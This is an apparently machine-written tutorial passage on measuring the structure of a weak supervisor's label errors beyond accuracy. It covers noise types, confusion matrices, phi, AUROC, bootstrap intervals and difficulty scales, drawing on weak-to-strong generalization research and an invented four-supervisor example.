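# Measuring the structure of a supervisor's errors beyond accuracy

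## Set up the comparison: two supervisors with equal accuracy and different errors

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from labeled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. The person or model that supplies the labels is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. Researchers usually summarize a supervisor's mistakes with accuracy, the share of labels that are right, but accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes occur. One supervisor with 80% accuracy may make mistakes at random, while another with the same accuracy may label the easy half of the items perfectly and do little better than guess on the hard half. Error structure is how errors are distributed across items, classes and supervisors at a given overall error rate.

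The difference matters most when the student is more capable than the supervisor. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so they tend to cancel out over many examples. If the errors follow a pattern, the student can learn it along with the task. Anyone who hopes to have people supervise AI systems that outperform them therefore needs to know what kinds of errors people make, as well as how often they make them.

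### Training a strong student on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the standard experiment. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models much smarter than people. Nobody had such a model to test, so they moved the whole problem down a size and let a small model stand in for the person. The experiment has three steps:

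1. Train a small model on gold labels (the labels that count as true), then have it label new items. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model on the small model's labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels instead. This gold-trained student serves as a ceiling, since it shows what the larger model can do with good labels.

The result is a ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

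$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{gold-trained accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

One of their experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the photographs right. The student was a simple classifier on top of a newer network that had learned from images without labels. It reached 63.7% with gold labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.58. A larger student reached 74.9% with gold labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's. It was more accurate than the first student, but its PGR was only about 0.42, because PGR measures how much of a particular student's ability the labels brought out, not how good the student is.

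A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as the same model trained on gold labels, and 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would score 0. The ratio is also unreliable when the supervisor and the gold-trained model perform almost equally well, because it divides by the gap between them. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the gold-trained model were all nearly perfect on them.

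Researchers still use this setup. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with four billion. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the base model. A PGR describes one supervisor, one student and one dataset, and does not generalize well to others.

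Students can also turn out very different when their supervisors are equally accurate. Burns and colleagues found this with synthetic labels that had identical error rates. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's is twice as large in one case as in the other. This matters when small models stand in for human supervisors, because Burns and colleagues warn that small models may not make the kinds of errors that people will make.

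### One row per item

Every measure of error structure starts from a single table with a row for each item. The central column is the error indicator, *e*. It is 1 if the supervisor's label differs from the gold label and 0 if the two agree. The average of *e* is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus that. Here are four invented rows, with two supervisors called H and L:

| Input | Gold label | H's label | *e* for H | L's label | *e* for L | Difficulty | Prompt |
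|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 15 divisible by 5? | yes | yes | 0 | yes | 0 | easy | short |
| Is 221 a prime number? | no | yes | 1 | no | 0 | hard | short |
| A full railway timetable, then: does the 9:40 run on Sundays? | yes | yes | 0 | no | 1 | easy | long |
| Six pages of a lease, then: may the tenant sublet? | no | yes | 1 | yes | 1 | hard | long |

The last two columns stand for any number of similar columns. A feature is anything computable from the input alone, such as its length, topic or format. Difficulty should come from a source other than the supervisors being compared, because otherwise "hard" just means "the items they got wrong". Chess puzzles, for example, have ratings based on how human players do on them.

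Some supervisors give probabilities instead of plain answers, as the small models of Burns and colleagues did on language tasks. A 55% "yes" and a 95% "yes" give the same *e*, but a student that trains on the probabilities receives different labels, so the probabilities are worth keeping along with *e*.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a statistics library built around nearly the same table, with an item identifier, a model name, a score and an optional subset. People tend to discard the identifier. Chandrahas wanted to compare nine language models on a public test of 14,042 questions, but found only their overall accuracies in print and could not compare them question by question, because error structure can't be recovered from an average.

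### Match the accuracies first

Two supervisors should have the same accuracy before anyone compares their errors, partly because the supervisor's accuracy appears twice in the PGR formula. If both supervisors have equal accuracy and are tested with the same items and the same kind of student, only the student's accuracy can differ in the formula. Any difference in PGR beyond chance then comes from the structure of the labels.

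Another reason is that unequal accuracy limits how similar two sets of errors can look. If one supervisor is wrong on 10% of items and another on 30%, the first can share at most a third of the second's errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* about error consistency, a measure of how far two labellers err on the same items. Only labellers with equal accuracy can reach every value on its scale. Earlier studies had compared people with image classifiers of very different accuracy. Two people tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a model, so part of the apparent likeness between people came from their similar accuracy, not from which images they got wrong.

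A clean way to match model supervisors is to train several candidates, of different sizes or for different lengths of time, and pick ones with equal accuracy on the items the student will train on. The experimenter can't set a person's accuracy this way, so if one supervisor is human, the experimenter picks a model whose accuracy matches that person's.

An easier way to equalize accuracy is to flip some of the more accurate supervisor's labels at random, but this obscures that supervisor's own error pattern. On yes/no items, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% means flipping one label in eight, and more than half of the resulting errors are then random. Dropping items until the accuracies agree is no better, since the choice of what to drop creates its own patterns. Only overall accuracy should be matched, because matching within each class or difficulty level would erase the differences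 in error structure that the comparison is meant to measure.

Sampling error limits how closely two supervisors' accuracies can be matched. With 2,000 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.9 points. If the two supervisors err independently, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that their accuracies differ. Both supervisors should label the same items, so that neither gets an easier set and their results can be compared item by item. This pairing makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a coding test with 164 problems, two typical language models must differ by about 11 points to count as different if the analysis ignores the pairing, and by about 8 if it uses it.

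### Held-out items and wrong gold labels

The supervisor must not have trained on the items in the table. A model can memorise the answers it trained on, so it makes too few errors on those items, and the errors it does make are a poor guide to how it will label new ones. Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept items that share a question or a passage in the same half. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of document pages, shows why this precaution matters. It found that about 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could label those pages from memory. The student also needs test items it has not trained on, so EleutherAI uses four separate sets: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training, and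 one for the final test.

The gold label may also be wrong. Since *e* only compares two labels, a supervisor who is right where the gold label is wrong is recorded as making an error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the test sets of ten popular datasets. If a supervisor makes 400 real errors on 2,000 yes/no items, and wrong gold labels fall independently of those errors, a 3.3% rate gives 66 wrong gold labels. The supervisor is right on about 53 of those items, which the table counts as errors, and wrong on about 13, which the table counts as correct. The recorded total is 440 errors. At 10.5%, the rate in the RVL-CDIP audit, the recorded total would be 526, and nearly a third of those recorded errors would be correct answers.

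In practice, wrong gold labels are unevenly distributed, which harms the study of error structure more than the study of accuracy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines vision benchmarks built by collecting images that models fail on. Human checks found that 36% of the labels in one such benchmark were wrong. A supervisor can therefore seem to struggle with hard items when many of those items are just mislabelled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels in language benchmarks to rules used in building the test, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer. Any of these could concentrate false errors in one source or one type of prompt.

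A second labeller can help identify gold labels that may be wrong. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model from a different family independently labelled 1,065 held-out items and disagreed with the gold label on 37. The classifier under study was wrong on 39.9% of those 37 items and 12.2% of the rest, so the contested items accounted for about 11% of its errors. Disagreement does not prove the gold label wrong, but one can recompute every measure without the contested items and be wary of any pattern that disappears.

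### Four supervisors with 400 errors each

The measures are easier to compare on an invented set of 2,000 yes/no items with correct gold labels. The true answer is "yes" for half of the items, half are hard, and a quarter have long prompts. Every combination of these properties appears in proportion, so 125 items are hard, long and truly "yes", 375 are hard, short and truly "yes", and so on. An item's difficulty therefore gives no information about its answer or length. Wen and colleagues similarly balanced true and false labels at every difficulty level in their coding data so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty.

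Four supervisors label all 2,000 items. R errs at random, H mostly on hard items, C mostly on one class, and L only on long prompts. These are their error rates:

| Supervisor | True "yes" | True "no" | Easy | Hard | Short prompt | Long prompt | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 400 |
| H | 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 400 |
| C | 4% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 400 |
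| L | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 400 |

Each supervisor's errors are spread evenly across the properties that do not define it. For example, H is wrong on 36% of hard items whether the prompt is long or short and whether the answer is "yes" or "no". All four supervisors have an accuracy of 80%.

### Phi, AUROC and the bootstrap

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two columns of ones and zeros. Write $n_{11}$ for the number of items with a 1 in both columns, $n_{10}$ for those with a 1 only in the first, $n_{01}$ for those with a 1 only in the second, and $n_{00}$ for the rest. Then

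$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

A φ of 0 means no association. For H, the first column is 1 on hard items and 0 on easy ones, and the second column is *e*. H makes errors on 360 of the 1,000 hard items and 40 of the 1,000 easy items, which gives φ = 0.40. The same calculation for R gives 0.

Phi can reach 1 only if both columns contain the same number of ones. All of L's errors are on long prompts, yet φ between its errors and prompt length is 0.87, because there are 500 long prompts and only 400 errors. The same limit applies when comparing supervisors: if their error rates are 10% and 30%, φ between their error columns cannot exceed about 0.51.

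AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen item the supervisor got wrong has a higher score than a randomly chosen item it got right, with a tie counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, and the value does not depend on how common errors are. For H, we can use difficulty as the score, with 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones. Hard items make up 90% of H's errors and 40% of its correct labels. The wrong item therefore scores higher with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The two tie with probability 0.42, which adds 0.21, so the AUROC is 0.75.

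The bootstrap puts an interval around numbers like these. Each bootstrap sample consists of 2,000 rows drawn at random from the table with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. We recompute the measure on a thousand or more such samples, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For H's φ of 0.40, the interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.43. With 200 items, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.50. Klein and colleagues used this method on published comparisons between people and vision models, and found that many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

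Each bootstrap draw should take a whole row, including every supervisor's label, to preserve the information about shared errors. If several items share a passage or a question, the draw should take the whole group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times larger once the calculation accounts for such groups. It also describes the bootstrap as unnecessary for a plain average, where a textbook formula works, but φ and AUROC are not plain averages. The interval covers only the chance variation in which items ended up in the table, not the variation from training the supervisor or the student again.

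### Five things to measure

With the table in hand, there are five things to find out about a supervisor's errors beyond how many there are:

1. Whether the error rate depends only on the true class, as it does for C, or varies between items of the same class, as it does for H and L.
2. Whether errors become more common as items get harder.
3. Whether different supervisors go wrong on the same items. The error rates above leave this open: two supervisors like R could share all 400 errors, or about 80 if they err independently.
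4. How well one can predict from the input where the supervisor will be wrong.
5. Whether a student that trains on the labels comes to repeat the errors on new items. This is the only one of the five that requires training a student.

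## Test whether errors depend on the class or on the individual item

A supervisor's error rate can seem harmless over a whole class even if the supervisor is wrong more often than right on part of it. A student that learns from the labels will tend to learn the wrong answer for that part. It therefore helps to know first whether the error rate is the same for all items in a class or varies among them.

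Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the supervisor's label. The standard types of label noise differ in what the probability $P(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)$ may depend on:

1. Uniform noise: every item has the same chance of a wrong label. R is an example.
2. Class-conditional noise: the chance depends on the true label but on nothing else about the input, so $P(\tilde{y} \mid y, x) = P(\tilde{y} \mid y)$. C is an example.
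3. Instance-dependent noise: the chance varies between items with the same true label. H and L are examples.

The names for these types of noise vary. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the uniform type "random classification noise" and calls instance-dependent noise "Massart noise" when every item's error rate stays below one half.

The errors of most model supervisors are instance-dependent in the literal sense, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input has an error probability of 0 or 1 on each item. It is more useful to test whether the error rate varies with features that a student could also learn.

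### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each label the supervisor can give. To estimate it, count how often each combination occurs in the table of items and divide by the row total. These are the matrices for the four invented supervisors:

| True label | C: "yes" | C: "no" | R, H and L: "yes" | R, H and L: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 96% | 4% | 80% | 20% |
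| no | 36% | 64% | 20% | 80% |

With 1,000 items in each class, the standard errors of these percentages are between 0.6 and 1.5 points, so C clearly differs from the others. But R, H and L have identical matrices. The matrix can separate uniform from class-conditional noise, but it can't detect instance-dependence.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to compare the two rows without gold labels. The user supplies a few items so ambiguous that an expert would be equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". Uniform noise leaves the labels on such items at 50% "yes". C would label 66% of them "yes", the average of 96% and 36%. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the original logistic regression with a more flexible model. Despite their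 titles, both papers assume that the error rate doesn't vary within a class, so neither tests whether noise is class-conditional or instance-dependent. Neither test should be able to distinguish H or L from uniform noise, because both supervisors make as many errors on "yes" items as on "no" items.

### Comparing groups within a class

One can detect instance-dependence by splitting the items of one true class into groups by some feature of the input and comparing the groups' error rates. Among the 1,000 items whose true answer is "yes", H makes 20 errors on the 500 easy ones and 180 on the 500 hard ones. Class-conditional noise would put about 100 in each group. The usual chi-squared statistic for this comparison is the number of items times φ², here 1,000 × 0.16 = 160. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.8 only one time in twenty. The "no" items give the same result. For C, the statistic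 is 0 in both classes, since it makes 20 errors in each half of the "yes" items and 180 in each half of the "no" items.

φ² also measures how much a grouping explains. The error indicator *e* has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every supervisor here. H's error rates of 4% and 36% each lie 16 points from the overall 20%, so the variance between its groups is 0.16² = 0.0256, which is 16% of the total. For L, a quarter of the items lie 60 points above the average and three quarters lie 20 points below it. The variance between groups is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, so prompt length explains 75% of L's error variance. The true class explains 16% of C's, but no grouping within a class explains any more of it.

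A negative result applies only to the features tested. Someone who grouped H's items by prompt length would find 20% errors in both groups and might wrongly conclude that H's errors are class-conditional. Trying many groupings risks the opposite mistake, because some will show a difference by chance. One safeguard is to shuffle the supervisor's labels among items of the same true class, rerun the whole search, and repeat this a thousand times. Shuffling preserves the confusion matrix but breaks any link between errors and inputs within each class, so the results show how large a difference can arise by chance.

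Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison with human labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Three workers labelled each image. About 18% of individual labels and 9% of majority votes were wrong.

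To group similar images, they trained a network on the original labels and used its internal representation to split each true class into five clusters. Then they counted how often each cluster received each label. As a control, they generated artificial labels that had the same confusion matrix as the human labels but did not otherwise depend on the image. The artificial labels had nearly the same frequencies in all five clusters of a class, whereas the frequencies of the human labels differed between clusters. A statistical test of the difference between human and artificial labels gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test pooled ten repetitions that reused the same human labels, but there is little doubt that these workers' errors depended on the image.

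Repeated labels show each item's error rate directly, so there is no need to group items. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) generated noisy labels for the same items ten times. The number of wrong labels per item clustered around an average when the noise was class-conditional, but the same items repeatedly got wrong labels when the noise was instance-dependent and came from a language model.

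Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, turn this idea into a single number, noise transition heterogeneity:

$$\text{heterogeneity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \bar{p}_i - \bar{p}_{y_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $\bar{p}_i$ is the distribution of labels that item $i$ receives, and $\bar{p}_{y_i}$ is the average of those distributions over all items with the same true class as item $i$. If every item in a group has the group's error rate, the value is 0 for R and C, about 0.05 for H and 0.24 for L.

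The researchers degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog, pixel noise and similar effects, and had four classifiers label them. Heterogeneity was above zero in all 45 settings, which is unsurprising because classifiers almost never give identical outputs for every image of a class. As the damage got worse, heterogeneity often rose at first and then levelled off or fell, because many badly degraded images received similar predictions. A supervisor's errors can therefore become more frequent without becoming more dependent on the item.

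### The one-half threshold

Instance-dependence matters most when it pushes some items' error rate past one half. Suppose a supervisor errs at a uniform rate $\eta$ on yes/no items, and a student is considering a rule that is wrong on a share $r$ of them. The rule disagrees with the supervisor's label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule is right and the label wrong. The total disagreement is

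$$r(1-\eta) + (1-r)\eta = \eta + r(1-2\eta)$$

If $\eta$ is below one half, a more accurate rule always disagrees less with the noisy labels, so the student can find the best rule by fitting them, even though many are wrong. At one half, all rules fit equally well, and above it the least accurate rule fits best.

The same reasoning applies within any group of items that the student can distinguish from the rest. A student that outputs the supervisor's most probable label for each combination of true class and group would score 100% when trained on R, which is right 80% of the time everywhere. It would also score 100% when trained on H or C, because H is still right on 64% of hard items and C on 64% of true "no" items. But L is wrong on 80% of long prompts, so a student trained on L would get every long prompt wrong and every short one right. It would score 75%, which is worse than L itself.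 If a gold-trained student scores 100%, the PGR is 1 for R, H and C, and −0.25 for L.

This idealised student needs enough data for the correct label to be the majority in every group. With only 11 labels in a group of H's hard items, the majority would be wrong about one time in six. Diochnos gives a standard bound in which the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the error rate. Raising the error rate from 20% to 36%, the rate on H's hard items, multiplies the number needed by 4.6, and raising it from 20% to 45% multiplies it by 36. H and R may both allow a perfect student given unlimited labels, but with a fixed number of labels H's student is more likely to get hard items wrong.

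The example also assumes that the student can represent the correct rule and doesn't simply memorise individual labels. It further assumes that the student can distinguish the groups, which is why it learns L's errors. A student that couldn't tell long prompts from short ones would see labels that are 80% right in each class and learn to answer everything correctly.

Finally, the input must determine the true class. If it doesn't, and the true answer is "yes" with probability $p$, C labels the input "yes" with probability $0.96p + 0.36(1-p)$. That exceeds one half when $p$ is above about 0.23, so C's student would answer "yes" even to inputs for which "no" is correct three times out of four. Uniform noise does not have this effect, which is why Poyiadzi and colleagues want to distinguish it from class-dependent noise.

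### A test that detects when a wrong label dominates

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested for instance-dependence without forming groups. They used Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs in 14 classes with many wrong labels. If noise is class-conditional, only a photograph's true class helps to predict its noisy label, so a model can do no better on new photographs than guess the most common noisy label for each true class. They calculated from a published confusion matrix that such guesses would be wrong at least 38.2% of the time.

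They then trained a network on half of the photographs with their noisy labels and had it predict the noisy labels of the other half. It was wrong only 16.1% of the time. Under class-conditional noise, the chance of an error rate this low would be below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The calculation treats 38.2% as exact, although part of it comes from an estimate based on about 14,000 photographs with corrected labels. Sampling error in that estimate is far too small to explain the 22-point gap, but 38.2% would be inaccurate if those photographs weren't typical of the rest.

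This test could catch the invented supervisor L but would miss H. The best prediction of H's label is the true answer, on easy and hard items alike, and it is wrong on 20% of items, exactly the rate class-conditional noise would allow. To predict L's labels, a model could learn to give the wrong answer on long prompts, which would make it wrong on only 5% of items. The test detects instance-dependence only if the most probable label varies between items of the same class. The Clothing1M result therefore implies not only that the errors are instance-dependent, but also that the most probable label is wrong for some of the photographs.

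### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the correct label only has to be more probable than each wrong label, even if it falls short of a majority. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showed this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by adding 20 noisy labels for each clean one, so that only about one label in seven was right. They also skewed the wrong labels toward particular digits, such as those most easily confused with the true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level when the wrong labels were spread evenly, until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

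This robustness took a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The noise never depended on the individual image, so the correct label was the most probable one for every image. The experiment is therefore good evidence about supervisors like R and C, but provides little evidence about one like L.

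Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) directly compared the noise types in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. They found that, in theory, a classifier for $c$ classes withstands uniform noise up to a rate of $(c-1)/c$, or 90% for ten classes. The limit falls to 50% if all the wrong labels for a class go to one other class.

They then flipped labels in CIFAR-10. For class-conditional noise, every image of a class had the same chance of a flip. For feature-dependent noise, the flips depended on how close an image looked to other classes. These are accuracies on clean test images for MixUp, a training method that blends pairs of examples:

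| Share of labels flipped | Wrong classes per true class | Class-conditional | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| 40% | 1 | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| 60% | 1 | 12.3% | 41.8% |
| 60% | 5 | 76.0% | 60.2% |

The class-conditional column follows the threshold closely. With one wrong class, accuracy collapses between 40% and 60% noise, as the wrong label becomes more common than the right one. With five wrong classes, 40% of the labels are still correct at 60% noise, while each wrong class averages 12%, and the student does much better. Accuracy declines more gradually under feature-dependent noise, presumably because different images cross the threshold at different overall noise rates. As a result, feature-dependent noise is worse than class-conditional noise in every row except the third, where it is better.

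The effect of label errors also depends on which items they fall on. On artificial two-dimensional data, Oyen and colleagues reduced accuracy most by flipping labels on the points farthest from the boundary between classes. Flipping only 10% or 20% of labels this way reduced it substantially. Errors on points that clearly belong to their class can create a new region where the wrong label dominates, whereas errors near the boundary affect items that were already uncertain.

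### What the noise type did to trained students

The most direct evidence comes from training the same student on two sets of labels with the same confusion matrix. Wei and colleagues did this with their human labels and artificial class-conditional ones. With a standard image network and ordinary training, the student was 4.5 to 6.0 points more accurate when trained on the artificial labels than on individual workers' labels. Because the confusion matrices matched, this gap reflects how the human errors were distributed within classes.

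The gap reached 9.0 points on a "worst" set, in which an image got a wrong label if any of its three workers had made a mistake. That set has a 40% error rate and concentrates errors on images that people find confusing, so it exaggerates the errors a single human supervisor would make. The gap also depends on how the student trains. With DivideMix, a method that identifies labels likely to be wrong and treats those images as unlabelled, the gap was at most 0.44 points on CIFAR-10. Another method, ELR, did slightly better on the human labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ordinary training produced a gap of only 1.2 points.

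Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with labels they generated themselves. They flipped the labels of the items that were hardest for a network to classify, so those items were wrong every time. At equal noise rates, networks fitted these labels more easily than labels with uniform noise, and reached a lower peak accuracy on clean test data. This is an extreme case because every flipped item is past the threshold. Real supervisors are unlikely to divide items so sharply.

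Newer experiments by Islam and colleagues suggest that knowing the noise type isn't enough to predict the outcome. They compared two sources of instance-dependent labels for CIFAR-10: imperfect classifiers labelling clean images, and their own classifiers labelling degraded ones. When about 19% of labels were wrong, ordinary training gave 79.1% accuracy with labels from imperfect classifiers and 78.9% with labels from images degraded by artificial snow. At higher noise rates, DivideMix and Co-Teaching, another method designed for noisy labels, failed on some labels from degraded images but worked on labels from imperfect classifiers at a comparable noise rate.

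One reason may be that severely damaged images from many classes get the same wrong label. Heavy pixel noise produced many "frog" labels, and blur produced many "cat" labels. Two supervisors with instance-dependent errors can differ from each other as much as either differs from a class-conditional one. All these students were image classifiers, so the gaps may be different sizes for language models.

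### Why some gold labels are necessary

It would be convenient to discover a supervisor like L from its labels alone. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method can do this in general. Their argument rests on two situations that produce identical labels:

1. For a certain kind of item, the true answer is "yes" 62.5% of the time. The supervisor turns a fifth of the true "yes" answers into "no" and makes no other errors. It labels half of the items "yes".
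2. The true answer is "yes" only 37.5% of the time. The supervisor turns a fifth of the true "no" answers into "yes" and makes no other errors. It again labels half of the items "yes".

The best answer is "yes" in one situation and "no" in the other, but even unlimited labels from the supervisor couldn't show which situation holds. More generally, suppose the two flip rates, from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes", add up to at most $\rho$ on every item. Then every learning method has some problem on which its expected error rate exceeds the best possible by at least $\rho/16$. In the example $\rho$ is 0.4, so that excess is at least 2.5 percentage points.

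This is a worst case, and many supervisors are easier to learn from. Im and Grigas cite an earlier proof that instance-dependent noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if each item's label is equally likely to be flipped whichever answer is true. H meets this condition, with error rates below one half. Learning the correct answers from L requires other information, because its labels look just like those of a mostly reliable supervisor on a task where the correct answer reverses for long prompts.

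A small set of gold labels can supply that information. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) combines a large noisy dataset with a small one that has both noisy and expert labels. The method uses the small set to estimate the flip rates and the large one to estimate how often each kind of item gets a "yes" label. The flip rates determine the threshold between the two answers. For C, an item should count as "yes" only if its estimated chance of a "yes" label is above 66%. The method keeps items that are clearly on one side of the threshold. The rest either go to experts or get provisional labels drawn during training.

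The method's guarantees cover both class-conditional and instance-dependent noise, provided the two flip rates add up to less than 1 on every item. L's rates add up to 1.6 on long prompts, so the guarantees don't apply to it. But L's high error rate would be easy to detect with gold labels for 50 long prompts. L would make about 40 errors on them, and a supervisor with an error rate of one half would make at least that many only about once in 80,000 tries. The same check is less conclusive for H's hard items, because an observed error rate of 36% on 50 items is only about two standard errors below one half.

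## Measure how errors change with difficulty

The invented table marks every item as easy or hard, and only supervisor H's error rate differs between the two. Real items rarely come with difficulty labels, so the experimenter has to choose a difficulty scale. Two reasonable scales can rank the same items so differently that a supervisor's error rate rises steeply with difficulty on one and hardly at all on the other.

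### What people find hard

The most direct measure of an item's difficulty is the share of people who get it right. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. It compared 39 language model configurations with 10,000 players per puzzle on 58 puzzles. Models tended to miss the words that players missed, but the rank correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42. For example, about 91% of players found "data", while the models missed it 94% of the time. Players could use hints, so this measure may make some words look easier than they are.

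On other tasks, people and models agree more closely about which items are hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares them on 160 items that ask for the best explanation of some facts. After adjusting for prompt length, human and model accuracy on each item correlated at 0.67.

Few datasets have thousands of answers per item. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) had three people attempt each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. This gives only a coarse measure of difficulty, because if half of all people can solve a puzzle, all three will still fail it about one time in eight.

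Chess puzzles have a much finer difficulty scale. The website Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and updates the Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) of both afterward. But a puzzle's rating covers its whole sequence of moves, and Burns and colleagues trained their models to predict only the first. A puzzle with an obvious first move and a difficult second one is therefore easier for these models than its rating indicates.

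Disagreement between labellers is another possible scale of difficulty, and it doesn't require gold labels. But it can't separate hard items from ambiguous ones, and an item that everyone gets wrong in the same way looks easy. Disagreement between humans also may not reflect how difficult an item is for a model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 meta-analysis of automatic short-answer grading, found that agreement between human graders on a question did not reliably predict how well a language model's grades would match theirs.

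### What models find hard

Most language datasets have no human ratings of difficulty, so Burns and colleagues used models to measure it. They trained models of several sizes on gold labels and tested them on held-out items. An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, gets it right. If only the second-smallest of four models gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the size of the third. A single unlucky error can therefore raise an item's difficulty, and the scale may not match what people find hard.

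Asking a model how hard an item is takes less work. In *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), 38 language models answered 60 graduate microeconomics problems. In separate calls, they rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Accuracy was 67% in the quarter rated easiest, 68% and 59% in the next two, and 38% in the quarter rated hardest. The ratings picked out the hardest problems but did little to rank the rest. These figures pool all the models, so they mix differences between models with differences between problems.

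Akimitsu also inserted an irrelevant passage into each problem. This cut accuracy by about 12 points, yet the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average (p = 0.07). A supervisor that doesn't notice its mistakes is likely to rate the items it gets wrong as easy, so its own ratings can hide how its errors change with difficulty.

An outside model can supply the difficulty ratings instead. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models under study, rate each task's difficulty once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. Keeping these ratings separate makes sense because the two kinds of difficulty can differ widely.

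### Four kinds of difficulty signal compared

Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, sorted difficulty signals by whether they come from people or models, and by whether they depend on the task. They used SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These were the four kinds:

| | From people | From models |
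|---|---|---|
| Independent of the task | Sentence length, word rarity, readability and similar features | Perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text |
| Dependent on the task | Disagreement between annotators | How confidently and consistently a model gives the right label during training |

Only the two task-dependent signals aligned with each other. The task-independent signals together explained less than 5% of the variance in annotator disagreement and less than 10% in how hard the items were for models to learn. SNLI's sentences are short, so length might matter more elsewhere, but it is a poor default measure of difficulty.

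Prompt length would be an especially misleading measure of difficulty for the invented supervisors. Anyone who treated long prompts as hard would conclude that L makes more errors on harder prompts and H does not.

### Keep the supervisor's answers out of the scale

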